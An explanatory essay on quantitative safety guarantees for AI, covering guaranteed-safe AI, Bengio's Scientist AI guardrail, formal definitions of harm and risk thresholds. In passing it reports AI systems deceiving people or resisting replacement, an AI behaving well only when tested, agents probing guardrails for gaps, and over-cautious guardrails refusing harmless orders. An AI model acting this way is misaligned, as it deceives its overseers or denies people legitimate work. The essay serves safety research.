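# Quantitative safety guarantees as a goal for AI: what guaranteed-safe AI and Scientist AI can and cannot secure

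## What a quantitative safety guarantee is and who seeks one

A quantitative safety guarantee for an AI system is a proof that the system will not violate a specified safety condition, or a justified upper bound on the probability that it will. Either one holds only under stated assumptions. Aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices have long had to pass rigorous safety certification, but developers of advanced AI mostly train a system to behave well, test it, and fix the faults they find. A group of computer scientists, several of them very prominent, considers this approach too weak for systems that could cause a catastrophe.

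Two research agendas seek a quantitative safety guarantee. Guaranteed-safe AI checks a system against a written specification and a mathematical model of the world. Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, starts from a trained predictor that has no goals of its own and uses the predictor's probabilities to block harmful actions. The agendas share a history and some people.

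### The form of the claim

Guarantees of this kind differ a great deal in detail, but each one boils down to a single line:

P(the system violates S | M) ≤ ε

The vertical bar reads as "given". The formula means that the probability that the system violates the specification S, given the world model M, is at most ε (epsilon), a small number.

A DNA synthesiser, which assembles DNA from a sequence the customer types in, is a good test case. *Provably safe systems* (2023), a manifesto for controlling AI by mathematical proof, describes terrorists who have an AI design a deadly virus and then hire a laboratory to make its DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro, who wrote it, propose synthesisers that will not run without a proof of safety.

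The specification S is a precise statement, which someone has to write, of which effects are acceptable. For the synthesiser, the easy version is a ban on making any strand that matches a list of known pathogens. Anyone can check compliance by comparing what goes into the machine with what comes out, but a buyer can order a variant that is off the list and just as deadly. A better S forbids any sequence that someone could use to make a pathogen, so it covers what happens later, outside the machine. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes specifications over inputs and outputs from specifications over inputs and outcomes, and usually favours the latter. Its own specification for DNA synthesis also requires the system to accept sequences that serve human health, because otherwise a synthesiser that rejected every order would pass.

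Once S concerns outcomes, the guarantee needs a world model, M, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. For the synthesiser, M has to relate molecular structure to disease. It also has to include an assumption, stated or implied, about whether a buyer can order a virus in harmless-looking pieces from three suppliers. Whoever signs the guarantee vouches for all of this, because the probability in the formula assumes that M is correct. If M is wrong about the pieces, someone could still build the virus even if the mathematics is flawless.

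Choosing any ε above zero means admitting publicly that some risk is tolerable. The number also means little without a unit, such as per order or per year. For a machine that fills 10,000 orders a year, a limit of one in a million per order allows up to a 1 percent chance of a dangerous strand each year.

Dalrymple and colleagues define the system that the guarantee covers as the AI together with the hardware and software around it, which here includes the synthesiser's lock and control chip. The verifier is the procedure that checks this system against S, relative to M, and produces the bound. Ideally it also produces a certificate, such as a formal proof, that outsiders can check for themselves.

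### Probability given evidence

Nobody will be certain that their world model is correct. One way to handle this is to treat the world model, M, as a set of competing theories, each with a probability that evidence can raise or lower.

Suppose an order comes in for an unfamiliar DNA fragment, and there are two theories about it, that it is harmless or that it codes for part of a toxin. Before any test, the designers give the harmless theory a prior probability of 99 percent and the toxin theory 1 percent (the figures are made up). A laboratory test then comes back positive. Toxin fragments test positive 90 percent of the time and harmless ones 5 percent of the time. These are conditional probabilities, the chance of one thing given another. Multiplying each theory's prior by the chance of a positive result under that theory gives 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009 for the toxin theory and 0.99 × 0.05 =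 0.0495 for the harmless theory. Rescaling the two so that they sum to one gives the toxin theory a posterior, or updated, probability of about 15 percent.

People often confuse the chance of a positive test given a toxin (90 percent) with the chance of a toxin given a positive test (15 percent). Even the lower figure exceeds any sensible ε, so the order should be blocked. Caution about harm can therefore require acting on a theory that is probably false, since the harmless theory is still more than five times as likely as its rival.

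By Bayes' rule, the probability of a theory T given data D, P(T | D), is proportional to P(T) × P(D | T). *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio's February 2024 proposal, applies this rule to theories that are computer programs. Each extra bit of a program's length halves its prior weight, P(T). Bengio keeps many theories under consideration because several often fit the data equally well. Ordinary training tends to settle on one of them, and if that theory is wrong, the system can be confidently wrong about whether an action will kill people.

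### Effects instead of goals

Much work on AI safety aims instead at value alignment, which means making an AI system's own goals or dispositions match human values or intentions. The difference matters most for agents. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities for AI safety, defines an agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, carry out multi-step tasks and interact with its environment, with little or no human oversight. An agent with bad goals may look for gaps in whatever restrains it, so it seems natural to try to give it good ones. But Song and colleagues concede that scientists still largely don't understand what goals, if any, today's leading systems have, and that alignment research in practice deals only with behaviour.

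A guarantee does not depend on the AI's goals. If an AI handles the synthesiser's orders, the guarantee holds as long as no forbidden strand leaves the machine, whether the AI is benevolent or hostile. Tegmark and Omohundro base their case on the fact that finding a mathematical proof can take enormous skill, while checking one is easy and mechanical. Even a hostile superintelligence cannot get a sound checker to accept a false theorem, so people can accept its proof without trusting the AI. Tegmark and Omohundro call alignment valuable but inadequate, especially since malicious users can get hold of openly released models. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise do not mind how developers produced the AI, or whether anyone can interpret its workings, provided the verifier can establish that its output is safe.

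An aligned system, if anyone could build one, would behave well even in situations nobody foresaw. This approach gives up that advantage, because a guarantee covers only what S and M describe. For example, the AI at the order desk could sell the customers' records or lie to the technicians without violating an S that mentions only DNA.

### The 2024 definition

David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and Joar Skalse, of Oxford University, led the drafting of the paper that named and defined "guaranteed safe AI". Their fifteen co-authors include Bengio, Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. The group objects to relying on testing. Users found ways round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, even though it had gone through several months of detailed evaluation. Similarly, people who test a synthesiser learn only about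 the sequences they try, and an attacker will try others.

On their definition, a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together produce the guarantee, and three criteria apply:

1. The specification encodes society's criteria for risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
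3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that bear on the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of including too much.

Covering all the relevant effects is by far the hardest requirement here. For the synthesiser, the model must cover everything relevant that a buyer might do with a strand. Overestimating the possible effects makes this more manageable. For example, a modeller who cannot tell which buyers are able to splice fragments together can assume that all of them are. The guarantee then holds despite the modeller's uncertainty, but the machine refuses some harmless orders.

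The definition admits guarantees of very different strength. The strongest is a formal proof that, relative to the model M, the system will keep to the specification for every input. A sound upper bound on the probability of violation is weaker; "sound" means that the true probability within M never exceeds the bound. An estimate that converges to such a bound as computation grows is weaker still, because the current figure may be too low. Counting such an estimate as a guarantee is generous, since the same paper's ranking of verifiers by rigour places convergence alone below the level required for strong guarantees.

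An appendix puts the definition in symbols. A policy π gives the probabilities of the system's next action after any history of observations and actions. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Using a set allows for Knightian uncertainty, to which nobody can attach a probability. The specification ψ assigns every pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, and the verifier V computes or estimates that value. The system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible set. If the value is the probability of complying with S and the permissible set runs from 1 − ε to 1, this definition reduces to the one-line claim.

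### Where the idea came from

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the architecture, with separate components for modelling the world, specifying a task and verifying a solution, arguably first appeared in the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1961.

Recent forerunners of guaranteed-safe AI include Christian Szegedy, who in 2020 proposed having AI work through the literature of mathematics and computer science, translate informal statements into a formal language and prove them. Such a system could do much of the verification. In 2022, Sanjit Seshia and co-authors set out principles for verified AI and argued that engineers can often specify safety for a whole system even when they cannot specify it for the parts. For example, carmakers can define what it means for a car not to hit anyone, even though nobody can formally define correct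 pedestrian recognition.

Tegmark and Omohundro take the strongest position, calling provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI" in their paper's subtitle. AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most cognitive work. They want chips that run only proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. They trace proof-carrying code to George Necula's 1998 thesis. The 2024 joint paper, which both men signed, takes a milder position. It recommends research on guarantees as one part of a portfolio that also includes testing and the study of models' inner workings.

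That paper came partly out of the AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where, according to its acknowledgements, Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Dalrymple realised how similar their agendas were. Early the next year, Dalrymple set out a research programme for ARIA and Bengio published the Cautious Scientist AI proposal, which already differed from Dalrymple's approach. Bengio wanted an AI to reject any action for which some plausible theory predicts major harm, and proposed training neural networks to estimate the probabilities, with safety bounds that improve as computing power grows. Bengio wrote that a mathematical proof that no such theory exists would be "even better", and credited that approach to Dalrymple.

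### The institutions, and how far they have got

Guaranteed-safe AI remains a family of projects at many universities and small organisations, and ARIA funds a programme based on Dalrymple's plan. Scientist AI has its own institution, LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit that began inside Mila, the AI institute Bengio founded. TIME reported its launch on 3 June 2025 with nearly $30 million from philanthropic backers, including Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy, and compared that with the roughly $200 billion that technology giants had spent the year before. LawZero's name alludes to Isaac Asimov's fictional zeroth law of robotics, under which a robot may not harm humanity or, by inaction, let humanity come to harm.

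In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio said he was motivated by a series of experiments in which AI systems deceived people or tried to avoid being replaced. As a remedy, he proposed a system without memory or goals that returns posterior probabilities for statements. It would first be used as a guardrail on other developers' agents, estimating whether a proposed action is likely to cause harm and rejecting it if so.

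In September, LawZero (2026) announced a further commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany for researchers, computing infrastructure in Canada and an office in Berlin. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* gave the split as C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, LawZero chose a nonprofit structure to insulate itself from market and government pressures. Insulation from government pressures will be harder to maintain with two governments as major backers, although Bengio had told TIME at the launch that he wanted governments to share in LawZero's governance.

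*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal safety argument for the predictor at the core of Scientist AI. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarises the result as an extremely small chance, under stated conditions, that training produces a dangerous system. LawZero makes a stronger claim on its website, writing in the present tense that Scientist AI offers "strong safety guarantees" a few lines after explaining that it is still developing the system.

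The *Singapore Consensus* is more cautious about the whole field. More than a hundred participants from eleven countries discussed the draft in April 2025, and the contributors include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Song and colleagues list guaranteed safety by design as a research priority and hope for risk bounds like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors. But they judged that, with the models and methods of 2025, such techniques could not give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems, the most capable ones. Supporters of guaranteed safety helped produce the document. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark sat on the planning committee that drafted it, and Dalrymple was a contributor.

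## Writing down what counts as harm

The first step towards a guarantee is to write the safety specification, S. This is easy for a drone that must stay inside a fence, but much harder when S has to rule out harm in general, because the verifier needs a definition that settles every case, including those people still argue about.

### How a specification differs from a reward function

Much of the AI safety literature describes good behaviour with a reward function, which scores outcomes so that training can maximise the score. Dalrymple and colleagues instead want a specification that a system can satisfy completely. If a synthesiser's AI earns a point for every patient its products cure, it can always earn another, and a capable AI has a reason to try ever stranger ways of doing so. But once the machine complies with "release no listed pathogen", it has nothing more to gain from that rule.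 A reward function can therefore serve as a specification, but only if it has an upper limit.

In practice this removes only some of the pressure, because the synthesiser's AI has to fill orders as well as comply with S. If the most profitable way to fill them relies on a gap in S, a capable AI will tend to find the gap.

Specifications can also express conditions that reward functions typically cannot. Temporal logic adds terms such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic, so S can require that no strand leaves the machine until the screening has finished. Counterfactual conditions concern what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a patient would have survived without the drug. Other conditions compare several runs of a system, such as a rule that orders differing only in the customer's name must get the same answer.

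### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each kind would provide if someone implemented it successfully. For the DNA synthesiser, the scale might look like this:

| Level | Kind of specification | Example for the synthesiser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The machine makes whatever customers order |
| 1 | A pool of human judges evaluates the system | Biologists review a sample of past orders |
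| 2 | A rule in natural language that a black-box AI interprets | "Make nothing dangerous", with a language model deciding what is dangerous |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | No strand matches a list of known pathogens |
| 4 | A logical formula in which neural networks supply some of the concepts | No strand is toxic, and a trained network decides what "toxic" means |
| 5 | A formula that AI assembles from parts, all of which people have audited | AI breaks "toxic" down into smaller biological conditions, and experts check each one |
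| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | Experts define in full what it means for a strand to help someone make a pathogen |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context | The rules also cover privacy, fairness and whatever else people care about |

The levels are ranked on the assumption that each specification works, so a higher level is not automatically safer in practice. A working list of pathogens is more useful than a flawed comprehensive definition of harm. Engineers already routinely write level 3 specifications for collision avoidance in robots and for medical device software. Level 7 amounts to writing down human values in full, which looks at least as hard as the value alignment that a guarantee was meant to make unnecessary.

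### Two formal definitions of harm

A formal definition of harm would be a step towards level 6, and two groups each published one in 2022. Both definitions build on a standard idea in philosophy, that an act harms you if you would have been better off without it. Taken literally, this means that a man who decides to keep his golf clubs harms the friend he nearly gave them to. Both groups avoid this result by comparing what happened with a baseline, but they use different kinds of baseline.

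Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default action, such as giving no treatment. The harm is whatever wellbeing, or utility, the person would have gained if the agent had taken the default action instead:

harm = max(0, U(default action) − U(actual action))

Where nobody can be sure what the default action would have led to, the formula averages over the possibilities.

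Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define harm using a default utility, d, roughly the wellbeing a person could reasonably expect. An act harms someone if it leaves them below d and some alternative act would have left them better off. The full definition uses a more careful account of causation, so a thief who robs you moments before another thief would have done so still counts as harming you. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), by the same researchers, measures the amount of harm as d or the utility of the alternative, whichever is lower, minus the actual utility.

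Suppose a chronic illness leaves a patient at 0.3 on a wellbeing scale from 0 to 1. An AI system prescribes drug A, which raises her to 0.6, when drug B would have raised her to 0.9. Did the system harm her, given that she is better off than before but worse off than she could have been?

If the default action is no treatment, the harm on Richens and colleagues' definition is max(0, 0.3 − 0.6) = 0. If clinical guidelines call for drug B and the default is to follow them, the harm is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. On Beckers and colleagues' definition, the result also changes with the baseline d, even though the patient, the drugs and the outcome stay the same. If d is 0.3, the level she started from, she ends up above it and is not harmed. If d is 0.9, she ends up below it and drug B would have been better, so the prescription harmed her, again by 0.3.

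The list of options matters as well. If the modeller leaves out drug B, perhaps because the hospital doesn't stock it, then no alternative beats drug A, and there is no harm under Beckers and colleagues' definition even with d at 0.9. Their example is a self-driving car that swerves into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, to avoid a worse crash. The manufacturer considers two options, swerving or doing nothing, and can argue that doing nothing would have been worse. Bob adds a third option, alerting him, and insists that he would have steered clear. The formal definition makes clear exactly what the two sides disagree about, but it does not resolve their dispute, and Beckers and colleagues do not mean it to.

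The two groups have criticised each other's definitions. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare and severe reaction. Beckers and colleagues object that under Richens and colleagues' definition, the doctor did no harm if following the guidelines is the default action, which seems wrong. Richens and colleagues reply that no action is harmful compared with itself, and that the sensible comparison here is with no treatment. They also object that Beckers and colleagues' test requires searching through every alternative action and many combinations of circumstances, which quickly becomes intractable. Beckers and colleagues expect the causal models to be small in practice, but even a simple model of drug doses has a continuous range of options, and most machine learning problems are far bigger.

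Neither group offers a general method for choosing the baseline. Beckers and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage because it reflects how people judge harm. For example, a diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. But the flexibility is a burden for the engineer who writes S, because the baseline has to be set for every kind of case before the system runs.

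The effort can still be worthwhile, as an example from Richens and colleagues shows. A disease kills half of the people who get no treatment. A gentle treatment cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the other 40 percent, half of whom die. A risky treatment cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. Either way, 20 percent of patients die, so a specification that only limits deaths does not distinguish between the treatments. But half of the people the risky treatment kills would have survived without it. Relative to no treatment, the probability of harm is therefore 10 percent for the risky treatment and zero for the gentle one, which is why doctors prefer the gentle one. This result depends on the baseline. *Quantifying Harm* compares each outcome with the best alternative, and Richens and colleagues point out that the gentle treatment is also harmful by that measure, since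 some of the patients who die after it would have lived with the risky one.

Scientist AI also needs a baseline. Bengio and colleagues compare releasing a prediction with withholding it, and they accept that this works only where withholding is the cautious choice. If a synthesiser refuses a vaccine maker's order during an epidemic, people may die, and a specification that treats refusal as the harmless default will not count those deaths.

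### Ways round the difficulty

Most proposals try to avoid a general definition of harm. The simplest approach is to write rules for a narrow domain. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "rulebook" of rules ranked by priority. A backup system would maintain a smaller core of these rules when the car leaves the conditions its designers planned for. They also list tasks that need no elaborate specification, such as building a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or AI chips that work only in certain places. Such rules are valuable, but they protect only against the dangers that the people writing them thought of.

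In wider domains, designers often replace harm with a proxy, something easier to measure that usually goes along with it. Proxies are vulnerable to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Richens and colleagues found an example in a statistical model of the drug aripiprazole, built from clinical trial data. Average improvement in symptoms is a reasonable proxy for what is good for patients, and an optimiser given only that proxy would choose the dose that maximises it. In the model, that dose causes about ten times as much harm, relative to taking no drug, as a slightly lower dose that achieves 98 percent of the improvement.

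When a safety guarantee relies on a proxy for harm and the proxy fails, the system still satisfies the specification S, the proof is still valid and the certificate still passes every check, so people discover the failure from the damage it causes.

Designers can also have a neural network learn the difficult concept from examples, as at level 4. One version of this is reward learning, which infers what people want from data such as their choices. Dalrymple and colleagues list serious problems with it. Even unlimited data usually fits several reward functions, and the result depends heavily on assumptions about how people's behaviour reflects their preferences. Nobody can simply read the trained network to see what it has learned, either. A verifier might prove that the synthesiser never releases a strand that the network labels toxic, but the network may have learned to recognise the kinds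 of toxin that laboratories studied most. The proof would then be valid but give very little information about whether the released strands are toxic.

A more cautious approach is to look for conditions that are sufficient for safety, even if they are not necessary. For example, S could require that an AI has no incentive to influence the outside world or even to find out about it. Such conditions also exclude much of what makes an AI useful, and the strictest ones leave a system that does nothing. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), which studies guardrails that act on probabilities of harm, lists as open problems how to keep a cautious estimate from massively overstating the danger and how much the caution would hamper an agent. Excessive caution is at least easy to see, because customers notice when a machine turns down their orders. Its owners then have a reason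 to loosen the rules.

Sanjit Seshia's system-level approach, which defines safety for a whole car rather than for its parts, avoids some of these problems. It works well when the harm is physical and the system has a clear boundary. It helps much less with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because "harmful" is just as vague for the whole chatbot as for any of its parts. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the person who follows it. Designers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to extract the chatbot's beliefs. A specification can also draw the system's boundary too narrowly. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the software specifications did not cover. To address this, Tegmark and Omohundro propose a hierarchy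 of specifications that extends down to the physical components.

In Scientist AI, by contrast, the designers describe the harm event, H, in ordinary language, and the predictor considers several interpretations of the description at once. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a system can then reject an action that is dangerous under only some of the plausible interpretations, instead of relying on a single one that may contain a loophole.

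Suppose H is "someone uses the strand to make a pathogen", and a customer will certainly use it to make a weakened virus for a vaccine. If the predictor gives a 20 percent probability to the reading in which a weakened virus counts as a pathogen, the probability of H is 20 percent and the guardrail blocks the order. The guardrail is being cautious as intended, but it blocks a vaccine. It can also allow a harmful order if the predictor considers the correct reading very improbable, because that reading then hardly raises the probability of H. H also misses harms that no reading of "pathogen" covers, such as a customer using the strand to make an addictive drug.

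The method also depends on the predictor interpreting the words as people do. Bengio and colleagues assume this and propose to test it with paraphrases, translations and contradictions. Some of their examples of H would need a good deal of interpretation, such as the system taking actions that "meaningfully reduce" people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. They leave the choice of H to people and argue that it need not be perfect because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis, though they concede that an H able to withstand optimisation would arguably solve alignment by itself. Nothing trains the predictor to get round H, which is an advantage over using H as a training target. However, if the guardrail controls another agent, that agent may search many possible actions for one that gets past it, and then the weaknesses of H matter again.

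### Do other approaches avoid the problem?

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal specification, or at least a formal statement of what the system should optimise, so the difficulty of writing one is not unique to guaranteed-safe AI.

A theorem by Richens and colleagues supports them. It covers AI systems that optimise any score based only on actions and outcomes, including a score learned from human feedback. If people's preferences depend on outcomes to some minimal degree, the environment can always change in some way that makes such a system's best policy needlessly harmful, even if developers retrain it in the changed environment. A policy is needlessly harmful if another would serve the user at least as well with less harm. The theorem uses the researchers' own definition of harm and doesn't show that such a change is likely, but it suggests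 that developers can't avoid the problem by leaving harm undefined and hoping that feedback will cover it.

Still, a guarantee needs a better specification than other methods do. Whoever writes S has to define harm correctly in advance, for situations that nobody has seen, while a person who supervises an AI and corrects its mistakes only has to recognise harm when it comes up. If S is wrong, a certificate that puts the risk at one in a million may still lead people to rely on a system they would otherwise have watched, whereas developers who have only tested a system know that their tests were incomplete. The reply therefore shows that the alternatives have a similar problem, but not that anyone can solve it well enough for a guarantee. The best argument for writing S down is that other people can read it and object before the system runs, as Bob could have done if he had seen the manufacturer's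 list of options.

### Can AI write the specifications?

Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI progress to make specifications easier to write. AI systems could propose them, criticise them and find cases where two candidates conflict. Recent studies have tested whether language models can do a basic part of this work, turning an informal requirement into a formal one that means the same thing.

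Some results are encouraging. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) describes a pipeline in which language models extract requirements from ordinary text, discard those that can't be verified against the system model, and translate the rest into queries for a verification tool. The paper reports semantically correct queries, but for only three scenarios, all involving software-controlled machines.

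In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a harder and much larger test. They gave three models a requirement and a program that was supposed to meet it, and asked for a formal specification. In 903 cases the program was wrong, and the models were not told. A faithful specification should make verification of a faulty program fail for the right reason, but each model wrote one for only about a quarter of these programs. In most other cases the specification was invalid, wrong or too complex to classify. GPT-5.5 wrote 33 specifications that let a faulty program pass, and 27 of them had apparently copied the program's error. Feedback from the verifier and repeated attempts raised the overall success rate only from 25 to 29 percent.

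These figures probably understate what AI can do now. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' thinking modes, none of the three models is still among the most capable, and some of the specifications that were too complex to classify may have been correct. But the copied errors are worrying for anyone who hopes to have AI write S by studying an existing system. If the system has a dangerous flaw, the AI may write a specification that permits it.

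AI can also check specifications that someone else has written. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is needed with the example of a program meant to sort a list. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The paper's benchmark has 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in four formal languages, including Dafny. All 182 defective Dafny examples pass verification.

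Amster and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 both the requirement and the formal statement and asked whether they matched. The average of its success rates on faithful and unfaithful pairs was between 80 and 84 percent. In their own tool, one model translates the formal statement back into English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compares the translation with the requirement. The tool scored between 88 and 93 percent, but most of the gain came from fewer false alarms, and catching unfaithful statements matters more for safety. On statements in the language Lean, the tool caught 88 percent of the unfaithful ones, while a single model given the same list of hints caught 96 percent.

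All of this evidence comes from fairly well-defined tasks such as textbook programs, contest problems and the control of machines. Everyone agrees on what a sorted list is, so a translation of "sort this list" is either faithful or not. "Do not harm the patient" has no faithful translation until someone decides whether to measure the harm from drug A against drug B or against no treatment. An AI that translates the sentence without that decision has to pick a baseline itself, and a checker that compares the translation with the original sentence has no grounds for objecting to its choice.

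## Setting the acceptable probability of harm

Once a specification defines what counts as a violation, someone has to decide how likely a violation is allowed to be. A limit that sounds strict can be very loose, depending on what it refers to, and it can be impossible to verify that a system meets a limit that is strict.

### Converting between units

Suppose an AI agent takes a million actions a day, and its developer guarantees that each action has at most a one-in-a-million chance of violating S. If every action carries that much risk, the agent will commit one violation a day on average. If the actions are also independent, so that one failure makes another no more or less likely, the chance of at least one violation in a day is

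1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

or 63 percent.

Designers can also calculate the limit per action from a yearly limit. The agent takes 365 million actions a year. To keep the yearly chance of any violation at or below 1 percent, they divide 0.01 by 365 million, which gives a limit of about 2.7 in 100 billion per action, more than 36,000 times as strict as one in a million.

Dividing in this way is safe even if the actions are not independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. But dependence can make violations cluster. Copies of one model share weaknesses, so an average of one violation a day could mean none for nearly three years and then a thousand in a single day, after somebody publishes a trick that works on all of them.

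A yearly limit still needs a defined scope, either each system separately or all of them combined, because a hundred agents that each just meet the 1 percent limit will together commit about one violation a year.

### Figures from aviation and nuclear power

Regulators in older industries have had to choose units too. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives its figures for aircraft systems in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets targets in *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), usually pairing a level that any new plant should meet with a much lower objective. Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1997) proposed using a figure for damage to a reactor's core, which may not hurt anyone.

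| Regulator | Event | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | One type of system failure that would kill two or more people | About 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| ONR | Death of a given person off the site from accidents at a nuclear site | 1 in 10,000 per year, with an objective of 1 in a million |
| ONR | Accidents at a nuclear site that kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 per year, with an objective of 1 in 10 million |
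| NRC | Damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |

The aviation figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that such faults should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours. Analysing every hazard together proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 types of catastrophic system failure and gave each an equal share of this limit, or one accident per billion flight hours.

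The one-in-a-billion limit therefore applies to one type of failure, and an aircraft may have a hundred such types. If airlines flew an illustrative 50 million hours a year in aircraft that only just met the limit for all hundred types, five aircraft a year would fail catastrophically. The FAA says its figures are not goals for the accident rate. It also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable the manufacturer thinks that failure is.

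British nuclear operators, too, must do more than meet the target. The law requires them to keep reducing risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. ONR warns inspectors against being drawn into arguments about refining a calculation until it just meets a target, because a small change in an estimate does not make an unsafe plant safe.

### The societal risk curve

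ONR's figure for 100 or more deaths could be extended into a societal risk curve, or F-N curve, which plots the yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill at least N people. A regulator can draw a limit on the same chart and require the curve to stay below it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that society could set the required level of safety for AI this way.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set one point on such a limit in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001): an accident that kills 50 or more people should happen at an industrial site no more than once in 5,000 years. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE has since withdrawn, extended this point to a line by assuming that accidents with ten times as many deaths should be a tenth as frequent, so the limit for 500 or more deaths is once in 50,000 years. It also drew a second line at frequencies a hundred times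 lower, below which the risk is broadly acceptable. Between the two lines, operators have to justify not reducing the risk further.

The slope of the line is a value judgement. Choosing a steeper line would mean judging one accident with 1,000 deaths to be worse than ten accidents with 100 deaths each. HSE noted that researchers had questioned building this aversion into the mathematics. The slope matters greatly for AI because the worst outcomes could kill so many people. Extending HSE's line to the deaths of all eight billion people, which HSE never proposed, would set the limit at once in 800 billion years, more than 50 times the age of the universe.

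A guarantee with a single specification S and a single ε fixes only one point on this curve. If S forbids any accident that kills more than 50 people, then an accident with 51 deaths and human extinction count as the same violation, with the same permitted probability. Designers who want to treat them differently need several specifications, each with its own ε.

### How far testing can go

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95 percent confidence that p is below one in a million, testers need about three million trials without a failure, because a system failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5 percent chance of passing them all. If one trial fails, they need about 4.7 million in total.

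The agent with a yearly limit of 1 percent would need about 110 billion trials without a failure, which would take 300 years at a million trials a day. Testing whether an aircraft meets a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours would take three billion flight hours, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, and conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. The test is weak evidence for this, since a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 percent chance of completing it without a failure.

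The conclusion also holds only for the conditions tested. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that other drivers may behave more aggressively around self-driving cars once the cars are familiar. More worryingly, an AI system might recognise that it is being tested and behave well only during the test, in which case more trials of the same kind would not help.

Engineers often reduce the number of trials they need by testing parts separately. If two safeguards each fail once in a thousand trials, and fail independently, both fail together only once in a million, and about 3,000 trials without a failure are enough to test each one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a similar approach, using several different models to screen for malicious inputs. However, models trained on similar data may miss the same inputs, and an attacker will look for inputs that they all miss. The FAA expects manufacturers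 to check for such common causes of failure. Without a good argument for independence, testers have to test the safeguards together, which again takes about three million trials.

Experience after deployment may not show whether a limit on harm has been met either. US health objectives for nuclear power limit the extra risk that plants pose to the public. In *Quantitative Health Objectives in a Performance-based Regulation* (2022), Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute argued that this risk is so small that ordinary statistical variation tends to hide it. If so, nobody could tell from health records whether a plant had met the objective.

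### Proposed thresholds for AI

In 2024, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended basing thresholds for AI misuse on expected harm, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). Expected harm is the sum of the sizes of all possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. In their method, these estimates help set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer has to add safeguards.

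At the Seoul AI summit the same year, sixteen AI developers signed frontier safety commitments, agreeing to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). They have since published mostly capability thresholds, without probabilities. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's 2025 framework refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" but gives no figure. OpenAI's 2025 framework describes what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no threshold for cyberattacks.

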